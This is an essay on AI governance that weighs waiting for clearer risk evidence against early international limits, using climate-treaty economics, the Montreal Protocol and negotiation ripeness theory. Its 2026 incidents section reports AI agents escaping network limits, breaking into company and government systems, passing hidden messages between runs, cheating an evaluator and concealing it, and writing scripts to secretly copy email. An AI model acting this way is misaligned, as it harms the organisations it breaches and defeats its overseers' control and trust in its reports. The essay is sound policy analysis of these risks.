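Barrett and Dannenberg (*On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, 2014) tested how precisely a group has to know the threshold. If it could be anywhere in a range of R chips, an extra chip is worth 15/R + 0.05 euros to its buyer, which is at least €1 only if R is 15.8 or less. With a range of 10 chips, four of the ten groups made themselves completely safe and the other six had at least a 30% chance of being safe. With a range of 20 or 30, every group failed. The two papers give identical figures for the known threshold and for the widest range, so those groups are probably the same people and should not count twice.

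For AI, the nearest equivalent of the threshold is the level of capability at which people could no longer regain control of a system. Governments have not agreed on an estimate of that level, or even a range. After an incident, they could be convinced that the level exists and still not know how close AI systems are to it.

But a bigger loss can make up for a vaguer threshold. With a loss of €100 instead of €15, the same formula allows a range of 105 chips, wide enough to cover the version in which every group failed. Governments that came to see losing control as several times worse than they had thought might therefore restrain themselves without knowing exactly where the danger begins. The experiments did not test a loss that large, and they left out inspections and penalties, which two governments could use on each other.

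In practice, better information would arrive while governments were already competing. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment that simulated this with 240 people in groups of six. Each player had $40 and could pay up to $4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund ended below a threshold, the players lost 90% of the money they had kept. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120, while the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. After five rounds, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range.

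| Information | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Known threshold of $120 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 throughout | 30% |
| Warning in round 6: between $84 and $156 | 40% |
| Warning in round 6: between $108 and $132 | 70% |

The vague warning hardly helped, while the precise one seems to have helped a good deal. But there were only ten groups for each kind of information, so the difference between 30% and 70% could be chance. Even after the precise warning, only a fifth of the groups paid the $132 that would have guaranteed they avoided the loss.

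### Should governments learn first and sign later?

Kolstad and Ulph ask whether treaties do better if countries learn how serious a common problem is before they join. Suppose there are 20 countries, and each country's restraint costs it 1 and gives every country a benefit of 0.1 if the danger is mild or 0.5 if it is severe, with equal odds. In Barrett's model, the number of members in the stable treaty is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up.

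| When countries sign | Members | Total gain from the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| After learning that the danger is mild | 10 | 10 |
| After learning that it is severe | 2 | 18 |
| After learning, on average | 6 | 14 |
| Before learning | 4 | 20 |

If countries learn before signing that the danger is severe, the treaty shrinks, because two countries gain enough from restraining themselves to do it even if no one else does, and the other 18 leave the work to them. Countries that sign before they know how severe the danger is accept a treaty of four, which does twice as much good in the severe case. Kolstad and Ulph find the same pattern more generally: learning first produces more members on average but a smaller total gain. Signing first and deciding what to do after learning is usually worse still, and in this example it produces a treaty of two members and an average gain of 9.

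The result reverses for most values of the model's parameters if countries dislike risk strongly enough. Finus and Pintassilgo did not find this loss in their model, where countries choose how much to cut, not just whether to cut.

The most important assumption for AI is that restraint by everyone would be worthwhile even if the danger turned out to be mild. The American government clearly doesn't believe that. Suppose instead that only two states matter, and that each gives up 1 by restraining itself. Restraint by either state is worth 0.1 to each of them if the danger is mild and 0.7 if it is severe. If they think the two are equally likely, they expect 0.4 from each restraint, so a joint pause would give each of them 2 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.2, and they refuse. If they then learn that the danger is severe, a pause gives each of them 2 × 0.7 − 1 = 0.4, and neither gains by leaving because the other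 would leave too. Clearer risks can therefore make an agreement possible between two sceptical governments that would have refused it before. This seems closer to the position of Washington and Beijing than the 20-country case does.

### What governments saw in 2026

In these models, every country learns the same fact at the same moment. The news governments got between May and July 2026 was messier. AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks evaded the limits on their network access, exchanged messages between runs that the company meant to keep separate, and broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. Nobody directed the individual steps, according to the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human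 Control*.

Anthropic then reported that its model Claude had breached the systems of three companies during tests, after a configuration error gave it internet access (CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* summarises both cases). Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, confirmed in September that an OpenAI agent had reached non-public files on a government health statistics site, although a review found that it had not accessed sensitive personal data. In November OpenAI disclosed that another agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*, the agent never ran them.

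The UN panel called the Hugging Face case one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of how people might lose control of AI. In Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said that the three conditions researchers had long named for losing control had now come together in a real system: a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and surroundings that allow it to. The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen, and it made no recommendations.

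Individual researchers went further. Jacob Coxon warned in September that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Evan Hubinger, who works on safety at Anthropic, put the chance above 10%, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*. Paul Christiano, who led safety work at the US government's main AI agency until this year and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave three lectures on the subject in November. In Christiano (2026), *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if developers build AI as fast as they can. Company heads also asked for a slowdown.

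On 21 September, 22 leaders signed the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Alexander Stubb launched with Norway's prime minister. They cited the recent incidents as a reason to act and called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluators and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene governments when AI crosses certain capability thresholds. The call is not binding and does not define those thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out, and it does not ask anyone to slow down.

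If Barrett and Dannenberg are right, the missing thresholds matter because fear of crossing a line encourages cooperation when players know where the line is. A threshold that diplomats picked for convenience would not frighten a government that thought the real danger began well beyond it.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026). Most of the signatories have no frontier developers, so they would give up little by supporting limits. Not all of the non-signatories opposed controls. Emmanuel Macron pressed for stronger ones the next day, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Later that week Trump and Xi agreed on their dialogue and incident line.

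The US federal process for frontier models is voluntary, while California and the EU impose binding duties, according to a comparison by legal scholar Federico Fusco described in Biometric Update. The UN General Assembly will hold an informal meeting on AI on 15 December, mainly to build support for its Global Dialogue in May 2027.

The evidence grew quickly, and at least 22 leaders found it convincing enough to cite. The two governments that would have to consent to a limit responded within about ten weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, but they agreed only to talk.

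### Danger that looks like power

An incident that demonstrates AI's dangers also demonstrates its capabilities. A government that learns a few hundred agents can break into a well-defended company may want fewer such agents in the world, or it may want them for its own cyber forces.

The formula from *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* shows how one incident can both strengthen and weaken the case for a pause. With a prize (W) of 1 and a harm (D) of 4, a government prefers to race alone if it puts the chance of losing control below W/(W + D), or 20%. Suppose its estimate is 15%, so it prefers to race. If an incident raises that estimate to 25% and nothing else changes, it prefers the pause. But if the incident also convinces it that the prize is twice as large, the cut-off rises to 2/6, or 33%, and it still prefers to race.

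American policy in 2026 showed both reactions. In June, after a reported bypass of the safeguards on two of Anthropic's models, Washington ordered the company to cut off foreign nationals, Biometric Update reports. The order treated the models as dangerous assets to be kept from others. In September, the incident line reflected a view of accidents as a problem for both countries. The two governments seem to have accepted that they share the risk of accidents while still competing over capability, but a limit on frontier AI requires them to see capability itself as a shared danger.

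This is the weakest of the four premises. Evidence of danger has grown, many governments say they believe it, and nobody can show that it is too late for an agreement. But neither the United States nor China has yet responded by offering to limit its own most capable systems. Twice this year, the United States has responded to concern about AI by restricting foreigners, first with the order to Anthropic and then with the November chip rule.

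This could change depending on the kind of incident. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, stresses that OpenAI's agents also took over a large part of the company's own computing infrastructure. An army has little use for a weapon that seizes its owner's computers, so failures of that kind are better evidence of a shared danger than a successful attack on someone else. If the next serious incident mainly hurts the country that built the system, and its government still responds only with controls on foreigners, the case for waiting will be much weaker.

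### Signs that come late

Policymakers have to make decisions about AI before they have good evidence of its effects. The International AI Safety Report, the scientific assessment that grew out of the Bletchley summit, calls this an "evidence dilemma" because early measures may prove unnecessary, but waiting for stronger proof could leave societies unprotected. Waiting makes sense only if the proof will come early enough to use.

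Warning signs can also mislead. In November, several American institutions suffered computer failures, and the homeland security secretary, Markwayne Mullin, said on television that a contact in the technology industry thought AI could be responsible. Investigators traced the aviation authority's failure to a router installation, JPMorgan Chase reported a software bug, and Microsoft blamed network capacity, according to IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026). A few more false alarms could make officials slower to believe a real warning. Barrett and Dannenberg write that early warnings about climate can also be wrong in both directions and tend to "arrive late".

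A late warning is less useful because restraint takes time to work. In the Australian game, a group could still add up to $120 to its fund if warned with five rounds left, but only $48 if warned with two left.

Some informed people think few rounds remain for AI. Amodei wrote in September that a more capable swarm with similar goals could take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027. Christiano thinks an out-of-control swarm could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and possibly succeed. The Global Dialogue meets in May 2027 and cannot bind anyone. Chatham House's two years of rising attention end around the start of 2028.

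These are forecasts by two people who worry about AI more than most. If September 2027 passes without anything like the event Amodei describes, the argument that there is time to wait will be stronger. Christiano's proposal depends less on the date. He thinks developers should probably slow down now, until they have the security, governance and risk management to slow down sharply later. On his view, a government that waits for conclusive evidence may be unable to slow development when that evidence arrives.

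### Will inspections get easier?

A separate argument for waiting is that verification tools will improve, which in Gan's model would let a pause last longer.

Current tools are unreliable even for easier jobs than policing a treaty. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in June, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity by its own agents on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Inspectors from a rival country would know far less than the company about what was running in its data centres.

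In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a better system, in which chips regularly store a fingerprint of the model they are training. Inspectors could then check a random sample of chips against the developer's records, without watching every run. Suppose a country has declared 100,000 chips and secretly uses 1,000 of them for a banned run. Checking 300 chips at random gives a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000. A real check would be less reliable, since the tools are still the prototypes that Barnett describes.

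Inspection also gets harder every year. If algorithms keep improving threefold annually, after three years the same run needs only 37 chips, and inspectors must check about 8,100 for the same 95% chance of detection. If the country has ten times as many chips by then, they must check about 81,000. Waiting for better tools helps only if the tools improve faster than the runs shrink and the number of chips grows.

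Existing chips also need to be fitted with the recorder, unless a software update can do the same job. If the world's AI computing capacity keeps growing at its recent rate, the capacity without a recorder would more than triple with each year of delay.

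## What does climate policy show about waiting for clearer risks?

Governments have already faced the choice between acting early and waiting for better evidence over climate change. In 1979 a group under the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C. The foreword to its report, the National Academy of Sciences' *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979), warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". Four years later, the National Research Council's *Changing Climate* (1983) reprinted passages from the Charney report and agreed with most of its science, but recommended more research and found no case yet for moving away from fossil fuels.

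Since 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, has published a major report every five to eight years. The wording grew firmer with each report, and emissions kept rising.

| Year | Event | CO2 from fossil fuels and cement (billion tonnes, rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | 20 |
| 1992 | UN climate convention, with no binding cuts | 23 |
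| 1995 | IPCC: the evidence suggests a "discernible human influence" | 23 |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol, with binding targets for rich countries | 24 |
| 2001 | IPCC: greenhouse gases "likely" caused most of the recent warming (at least 66%) | 26 |
| 2007 | IPCC: "very likely" (at least 90%) | 31 |
| 2013 | IPCC: human influence "extremely likely" the main cause (at least 95%) | 35 |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement, in which each country sets its own target | 35 |
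| 2021 | IPCC: human influence on warming is "unequivocal" | 37 |
| 2026 | Climate summit in Turkey ends without agreement | 38 |

Scientists established that humans were causing global warming long before they could say how severe it would be. The IPCC's *Stabilization of Atmospheric Greenhouse Gases* (1997) still used Charney's range of 1.5°C to 4.5°C of warming for a doubling of CO2, and the IPCC did not narrow the likely range to 2.5°C to 4°C until 2021. Governments could likewise accept that AI is dangerous long before they know at what point the danger begins.

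The table does not rule out an effect of certainty, because nobody can observe what emissions would have been without it. Total CO2 emissions, including those from deforestation, grew by 0.3% a year over the past decade, down from 1.7% a year in the decade before, according to the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026). Before the Paris Agreement, forecasters expected more than 4°C of warming. If countries carried out all their current plans, warming would be just over 2.5°C.

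### Washington's changes of mind

American climate policy has followed elections more closely than evidence. In 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that spared developing countries from limits, and the United States never ratified the Kyoto Protocol. George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001, the same year the IPCC first said that greenhouse gases had likely caused most of the warming of the previous 50 years.

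The United States joined the Paris Agreement in 2016 under Obama, left in November 2020 under Trump, returned in February 2021 under Biden and left again on 27 January 2026, according to Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026). The article also quotes the Brazilian diplomat who led the previous climate summit as saying that no other country has followed. EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that the United States is also due to leave the 1992 climate convention in 2027.

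The United States sent no delegation to November's UN climate summit in Antalya, the second in a row it has missed. The talks collapsed because countries could not agree on whether to mention phasing out fossil fuels (CBS News, *U.N. COP31 climate conference ends with no agreement*). American governors and members of Congress went anyway and promised that the United States would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). A return would be the country's third entry in under 15 years.

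### The case for cutting later

In the 1990s, economists and climate scientists argued about whether waiting was a mistake. In *Economic and environmental choices in the stabilization of atmospheric CO2 concentrations*, Wigley, Richels and Edmonds (1996) pointed out that the long-run concentration of CO2 depends mainly on total emissions over a century, so the world could emit as usual for a few decades, cut steeply afterwards and still reach the same concentration.

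Tol (1998), in *The Optimal Timing of Greenhouse Gas Emission Abatement*, lists their four reasons for thinking that this would be cheaper:

1. Power stations last for decades, and scrapping them early wastes money.
2. Alternatives to fossil fuels will get cheaper.
3. Money spent later costs less in today's terms, because people can invest it in the meantime.
4. Oceans and plants have more time to absorb CO2 that people emit early.

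The second and third reasons alone make a large difference. Suppose an emissions cut costs $100 today, technology gets 1% cheaper each year, and economists discount future costs by 5% a year. Making the same cut 20 years later costs 100/(1.01²⁰ × 1.05²⁰), or $31 in today's money. At a 3% discount rate, it costs $45.

The fourth reason depends heavily on the target. The IPCC's 1997 paper compares how much carbon the world could emit between 1991 and 2100 if it cut emissions early or late. For a ceiling of 550 parts per million (ppm), about twice the pre-industrial concentration, the world could emit 990 billion tonnes with late cuts and 870 billion with early cuts, a difference of 14%. For a ceiling of 450 ppm, the figures are 650 and 630 billion, a difference of only 3%.

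Waiting to cut emissions would still have required power companies to stop replacing old coal plants with new ones, and it would have required somebody to develop cheaper alternatives.

### The reply: the target is uncertain and change is slow

Ha-Duong, Grubb and Hourcade (1997), in *Influence of socioeconomic inertia and uncertainty on optimal CO2-emission abatement*, kept the discounting and the 1% technical progress but assumed that rapid change was expensive and that nobody yet knew the right CO2 ceiling.

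In their model, the cost in any year is proportional to x² + D²A², where x is the share of emissions that the world has cut, A is how much that share rises in a year, and D is the number of years the energy system takes to change. The second term is the cost of adjustment. Suppose D is 50 and the world wants to cut emissions by 40%. If it takes 40 years, A is 0.01 and the second term is (50 × 0.01)² = 0.25 a year, or 10 in total. If it waits and makes the same cut in 20 years, A is 0.02 and the term is (50 × 0.02)² = 1 a year, or 20 in total. Halving the time therefore doubles the total cost of adjustment before discounting.

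Earlier models in effect set D at about 20 years, roughly the life of cars and power stations. Ha-Duong and colleagues thought 50 was more realistic, because cities, roads and ports last longer than power stations and new energy sources have historically taken about 50 years to spread. They calculated the cheapest policy for each value of D, and how much more the world would pay if it began cutting emissions in 2020 instead of 1997.

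| CO2 ceiling | Cheapest cut by 2020 | Extra cost of waiting, D = 50 | Extra cost of waiting, D = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 ppm, known from the start | 19–24% | 70–72% | 25–32% |
| 550 ppm, known from the start | 3–7% | 8–10% | 2–3% |
| 450, 550 or 650 ppm, unknown until 2020 | 9–14% | | |

If governments knew that the ceiling was 550 ppm, they could wait at little cost, much as Wigley and colleagues had argued. If ceilings of 450, 550 and 650 ppm were equally likely, governments should cut emissions two to three times as much by 2020, because preparing for too high a ceiling is the worse mistake. Governments that prepared for 650 ppm and then learned that the ceiling was 450 would have to rebuild their energy systems in a hurry, while preparing for 450 when 650 was safe would waste some money.

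Governments should also do more before clear evidence arrives if they expect to wait longer for it. With D at 50 and a 3% discount rate, the cheapest cut by 2020 is 14% if governments learn the ceiling in 2020, but 21% if they learn it in 2035.

That result depends on the strict assumption that governments must meet the final ceiling whatever it costs, as the IPCC's *Progress since the Second Assessment Report on Decision Analytical Frameworks* points out. Governments willing to overshoot would have less reason to hedge. Researchers also disagree about technology. In a model by Schwoon and Tol, the prospect of learning from early cuts adds little to the case for making them when change is slow, and may even weaken it.

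Grübler and Messner (1998), in *Technological change and the timing of mitigation measures*, reproduced the late-cut path almost exactly by assuming a 7% discount rate and technology that never improves. Assuming a lower rate, or technology that improves with use, moved the cuts earlier. They still concluded that early action should consist more of research and demonstration plants than of deep cuts. By the end of the 1990s, then, hardly anyone in the dispute defended doing nothing, and the disagreement was over how much of the early effort should be emissions cuts.

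Ha-Duong and colleagues' figures imply that without any climate policy the world would have emitted about 11.1 billion tonnes of carbon from fossil fuels in 2020. In 2019, the last year before the pandemic, it emitted about 10.1 billion, or 9% less. That is at the bottom of the range they recommended when the ceiling on CO2 is uncertain, and it was partly due to the collapse of Soviet industry rather than to policy. The reduction was far smaller than a 450 ppm ceiling required. Atmospheric CO2 will reach 427.7 ppm in 2026, and even at its average pace since 1990, about 2 ppm a year, it would pass 450 ppm in 11 years.

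### Will later governments keep to the plan?

Tol's own objection to waiting is political. The cheapest path postpones the hard cuts and assumes that a single planner, who lives for a century, will eventually make them. But those cuts would fall to a later government, which would have strong reason to weaken the target because its costs would have risen while the danger looked much the same. An earlier government could set money aside to compensate it, but the later one could take the money and weaken the target anyway. In *Short-Term Decisions Under Long-Term Uncertainty*, Tol (1997) therefore concludes that present governments should cut emissions more if they suspect that later ones will be less ambitious.

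Recent events fit this prediction quite well. The European Union has loosened its phase-out of petrol cars and Canada has abolished its carbon charge on consumers' fuel, according to a New York Times report relayed by the Egyptian news site El Balad. The UN's latest estimate is that greenhouse gas emissions must fall by 45% between 2025 and 2035 for warming to be back at 1.5°C by the end of the century. National plans would cut them by at most 15%, according to dpa-AFX's *Weltweite CO2-Emissionen steigen* (2026).

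An AI agreement that schedules a pause years ahead, as the AI Futures Project's Plan A does, has the same weakness, because a new American president could take office before the pause begins.

### What delay has cost

Most estimates of the cost of delay made since the 1990s are higher than those of Ha-Duong and colleagues. *The Cost of Delaying Action to Stem Climate Change*, a 2014 research review by the White House Council of Economic Advisers, concluded that each decade of delay raises the cost of reaching a given target by about 40% on average. Compounded over the 23 years from 1997 to 2020, that would more than double the cost, compared with a 70% increase in the worst cases of the 1997 study. The comparison is loose because the studies used different targets and starting dates.

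The required speed of cuts is easier to calculate. If emissions fall in a straight line to zero, total future emissions equal half of today's annual emissions multiplied by the number of years the fall takes. In 2020 the IPCC's best estimate was that the world could emit another 500 billion tonnes of CO2 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. At 42 billion tonnes a year, that allowed 24 years to reach zero. The Global Carbon Project now puts the remainder at 150 billion tonnes and annual emissions at 43.3 billion, which allows seven years. Over about seven years of delay, the time available to reach zero has shrunk by 17 years, partly because scientists revised the total.

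Even on the UN's new path, in which warming exceeds 1.5°C for a while, emissions would have to fall by about 4% a year until 2030, 8% a year from 2030 to 2035 and 11% a year from 2035 to 2040.

### Plants that commit their owners

Existing equipment explains much of this. In *Understanding carbon lock-in*, Gregory Unruh (2000) argued that fossil fuels persist even where cheaper alternatives exist because technologies and institutions developed together. Engineers train on existing machines, regulators guarantee utilities a return on existing plants, and governments build roads for existing cars.

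Researchers can estimate part of this lock-in by adding up what existing power plants, vehicles and factories will emit if they run for a normal lifetime. Davis, Caldeira and Matthews (2010), in *Future CO2 Emissions and Climate Change from Existing Energy Infrastructure*, estimated 496 billion tonnes of CO2. Tong and colleagues (2019), in *Committed emissions from existing energy infrastructure jeopardize 1.5 °C climate target*, estimated 658 billion, plus 188 billion from planned power plants. By then, existing equipment alone would emit more than the 420 to 580 billion tonnes left for 1.5°C unless its owners closed some of it early.

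AI hardware wears out within a few years, so it commits its owners for much less time than fossil fuel infrastructure does. The institutional lock-in Unruh describes could last longer, since hospitals and armies that reorganise around AI will still depend on it after they replace the chips.

### How solar power got cheap

The best evidence for waiting is that clean technology became much cheaper, as Wigley and colleagues expected. According to the IPCC's 2022 report on cutting emissions, the unit costs of solar power and lithium-ion batteries both fell by 85% between 2010 and 2019. The Global Carbon Project reports that solar power, wind power and electric vehicles now meet two thirds of the growth in the world's energy demand. Governments that would have refused large emissions cuts in 1997 could promise them later at a much lower cost.

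But the price fell because manufacturers learned by producing panels, not simply because time passed. Solar panels have become roughly 20% cheaper each time the total number produced has doubled. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase, reduce the cost to 0.8¹⁰, or 11% of where it began. If nobody buys panels, the price hardly moves. Grübler and Messner wrote in 1998 that technological change "does not fall from heaven". Germany subsidised solar power from 2000, when it was still far more expensive than coal, and Chinese factories then expanded to meet the demand.

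Cheap substitutes for fossil fuels also haven't solved the problem. Fossil emissions should fall by 0.4% in 2026, but partly because the war with Iran disrupted oil supplies. The Global Carbon Project says clean energy is not yet growing fast enough for a lasting decline.

### Why ozone was easier

The 1987 Montreal Protocol is the usual example of governments acting before they were certain. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica had fallen by more than a third in the southern spring. Some researchers still blamed the loss on winds or solar activity when 24 countries signed the protocol on 16 September 1987 and promised to halve their use of the main CFCs by 1999.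 Two weeks later, an American team announced results from research flights that largely settled the cause.

CFC producers did not have substitutes on the market either. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, had largely stopped looking for replacements around 1980. In September 1986 it endorsed international limits and said it could have substitutes ready in about five years if rules created a market for them. American producers also faced possible national rules that would not apply to their foreign competitors. The protocol created a market for substitutes, and in March 1988 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs altogether.

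The decision to join the Montreal Protocol was also unusually easy for the United States. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites official estimates that the protocol would cost the country $21 billion and bring it $3,575 billion in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. Even if the United States had cut CFCs alone, it would have gained $1,363 billion. In Barrett's terms, the benefit of a country's own restraint (b) was far larger than its cost (c), so the United States had reason to act even without a treaty. For the Kyoto Protocol, Sunstein cites an estimate of $325 billion in costs and $12 billion in benefits. Other economists dispute those figures, but the estimates help explain why one president championed the Montreal Protocol and another abandoned Kyoto.

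### Which case is AI closer to?

| | Ozone in 1987 | Climate in 1992 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the harm? | Everyone, including citizens of the producing countries | Poor countries most | Probably everyone, including the country at fault |
| How fast does it come? | Over decades | Over decades and centuries | Unknown, perhaps within months |
| Who has to act first? | A few producing countries | Nearly every large economy | The United States and China |
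| Are there substitutes? | Within about five years | Only expensive ones | None for the most capable systems |

AI looks more like ozone depletion than climate change in the number of parties involved and in who would suffer. The IPCC's 1997 paper estimated that 2.5°C of warming would cost rich countries 1–1.5% of national income a year and poor ones 2–9%, so the countries that emitted most stood to lose the smallest share of their income. A government that lost control of an AI system would not be shielded from the harm in this way.

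Frontier AI is harder to replace than CFCs were, and probably harder to replace than fossil fuels. A refrigerator works about as well with a different gas, but nobody knows how to get what governments and companies want from frontier AI without building it. Far more money is also at stake. Washington expected to lose $21 billion over CFCs, while four American companies alone are spending more than $700 billion this year. A country that gave up frontier AI might also risk military defeat, which was not a danger with CFCs.

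AI is developing too fast for the percentages from climate economics to apply, but the rule behind them still does. Waiting was cheap when the world would take much longer to reach the ceiling than to change its energy system, and expensive when it would not. For AI, the rule compares the time until systems become dangerous with the time needed to negotiate limits and set up ways to check them. The Montreal Protocol took about two years to negotiate after the 1985 framework convention, and more than another year to take effect. Anyone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s can therefore wait a few years with little harm, as with a 550 ppm ceiling, but anyone who thinks Christiano may be right about 2027 is already late in starting.

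Most governments do not know which of these is true, and Ha-Duong and colleagues found that moderate early effort was cheapest under that uncertainty. Their strictest assumption, that the world must stay below the ceiling at any cost, suits AI better than climate, because the world can exceed 1.5°C and perhaps cool down again but might not recover from losing control of AI.

The example of solar power suggests that some of the early effort should go into verification tools, the nearest thing AI has to a technology that could make a later agreement cheaper. Like solar panels, these tools are unlikely to improve just because time passes. Governments could buy chips with built-in recorders for their own data centres now, before any treaty requires them, as Germany paid for solar panels when coal was cheaper. They would pay more for each chip than later buyers, but manufacturers and inspectors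 would have several years of practice by the time anyone needed to rely on the recorders.

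## Are the United States and China ready to negotiate limits?

Better inspection tools help only governments that want an agreement enough to negotiate one. People who study peace talks call this condition ripeness, and the best-known account of it is *Ripeness*, by the political scientist Zartman (2000). Zartman focuses on the timing of negotiations, while most research focuses on the content of proposals. He thinks rivals settle only after their attempts to win alone have failed, and that they then accept proposals they had ignored for years.

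### What makes a conflict ripe

According to Zartman, serious talks can begin only when both sides perceive a mutually hurting stalemate and a way out. In a mutually hurting stalemate, neither side can escalate to victory and the deadlock hurts both, though not always equally. To see a way out, neither side needs a particular solution in mind, but each must think that negotiation could produce one and that its rival is also willing to look for one. A recent or approaching catastrophe helps by setting a deadline, but it is not essential.

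El Salvador's civil war is one of Zartman's examples. In November 1989 the rebels fought their way into the capital but could not set off an uprising or bring down the government, and the army could not crush them. Alvaro de Soto, the UN diplomat who mediated, thought the offensive showed both sides that neither could win.

If the leaders don't believe they are stuck, it makes no difference that everyone else does. Zartman says that as a conflict ripens, the parties stop seeing it as a prisoner's dilemma and start seeing it as a game of chicken, in which continuing to fight is the worst outcome for both. In Gan's example, each country gets 1.0 if both race and 0.6 if it pauses while the other advances. If both governments put the chance of catastrophe in a joint race above 53%, instead of Gan's 40%, and nothing else changed, racing together would be worth less than 0.6 to each and the game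 would become chicken. The same belief would make an agreement harder to enforce, because neither country would resume racing if its rival cheated.

Ripeness explains only how talks begin. To finish them, the parties need what Zartman calls a mutually enticing opportunity, a settlement that both prefer to the status quo. Zartman (2007) argues in *Ripeness revisited* that a deal made only to stop the pain tends to break down once one side thinks it can win again, as happened in Vietnam between 1973 and 1975.

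The psychologist Dean Pruitt reworked ripeness theory into readiness theory. Pruitt (2005), in *Whither Ripeness Theory?*, assesses each side separately and argues that its degree of readiness depends on its motivation to end the conflict and its optimism that talks will succeed. Pruitt (2015), in *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict*, adds pressure from powerful outsiders and notes that exploratory talks require less readiness than full negotiations. Two governments can therefore be ready to discuss AI without being ready to limit it. Cantekin, in *Ripeness and Readiness Theories in International Conflict Resolution*, suggests using readiness theory to understand each party, then ripeness theory to see whether the two match.

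### Can anyone recognise ripeness beforehand?

Kleiboer (1994), in *Ripeness of Conflict*, found the concept of ripeness problematic and proposed "willingness" instead. Kleiboer and other critics object that analysts call a moment ripe because talks succeeded and blame bad timing when talks fail. Zartman replies that researchers can look for a stalemate and a way out whether or not talks follow.

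That answers the objection to the definition, but much of the evidence comes from diplomats looking back. Chester Crocker, who mediated between Angola, Cuba and South Africa, wrote in 1992 that their conflict had ripened in the second half of 1987. Diplomats find ripeness harder to judge at the time. In June 1991 James Baker, then US secretary of state, concluded after a visit to Belgrade that Yugoslavia's leaders would not talk seriously until they felt more danger. Richard Holbrooke, who later negotiated the Bosnian peace, called this "a crucial misreading".

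Studying only conflicts that led to talks also reveals little about whether a hurting stalemate makes talks more likely. Suppose 20 of 100 conflicts led to talks, and 18 of those 20 had a hurting stalemate. If 72 of the other 80 had one too, the rate would be 90% in both groups, and knowing that a conflict had reached a stalemate would not help predict whether talks would follow.

Schrodt, Yilmaz and Gerner (2003), in *Evaluating “Ripeness” and “Hurting Stalemate” in Mediated International Conflicts*, tried to measure without hindsight whether a conflict was ripe for negotiation. They used software to count hostile and cooperative events in news reports on four conflicts, in Lebanon, the Palestinian territories, the Balkans and West Africa. The level of conflict was a poor indicator because it was high both before and after talks. A rise in conflict over eight months was a better one. It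 tended to accompany talks, and conflict was falling 8 to 12 months later in three of the cases and 12 to 16 months later in the Israeli-Palestinian one.

Schrodt and colleagues call this a "mixed success". In three of the four cases, their measure of cooperation rose and fell almost exactly as conflict did, probably because reporters lose interest when the fighting dies down. The measure also relies on news reports of events, while Zartman's theory is about what leaders believe.

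Other findings are mixed too. In *Moments of Opportunity*, Greig (2001) found that the conditions for short-term success in mediation between long-standing rivals differ significantly from those that improve relations later. *Moments mûrs pour résoudre un conflit* cites several researchers who think Zartman's followers have overestimated how much a hurting stalemate helps to start mediation.

A fair test of readiness to negotiate would set its criteria before the outcome is known. *Timing Mediation Initiatives*, by Zartman and de Soto, lists signs that mediators can look for, including failed attempts to escalate, costs above what leaders promised, and dropped preconditions. The ideal sign would be a statement such as "We found ourselves stalemated in the conflict and it hurt".

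For the United States and China, observers could ask two questions in July 2027:

1. Has a senior official on each side said publicly that their country cannot win the AI race, or that winning would not make it safe?
2. Has each government described checks that it would accept in its own data centres?

If the answers are no and the two countries are negotiating a cap on AI capability anyway, Zartman's theory is wrong about this case. Yes answers without talks would not refute it, because he claims only that ripeness is necessary for talks. Pruitt's version is easier to test because it implies that rivals who show more of these signs start talks more often, which researchers can check across many pairs of rivals.

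### Do both sides think they cannot win?

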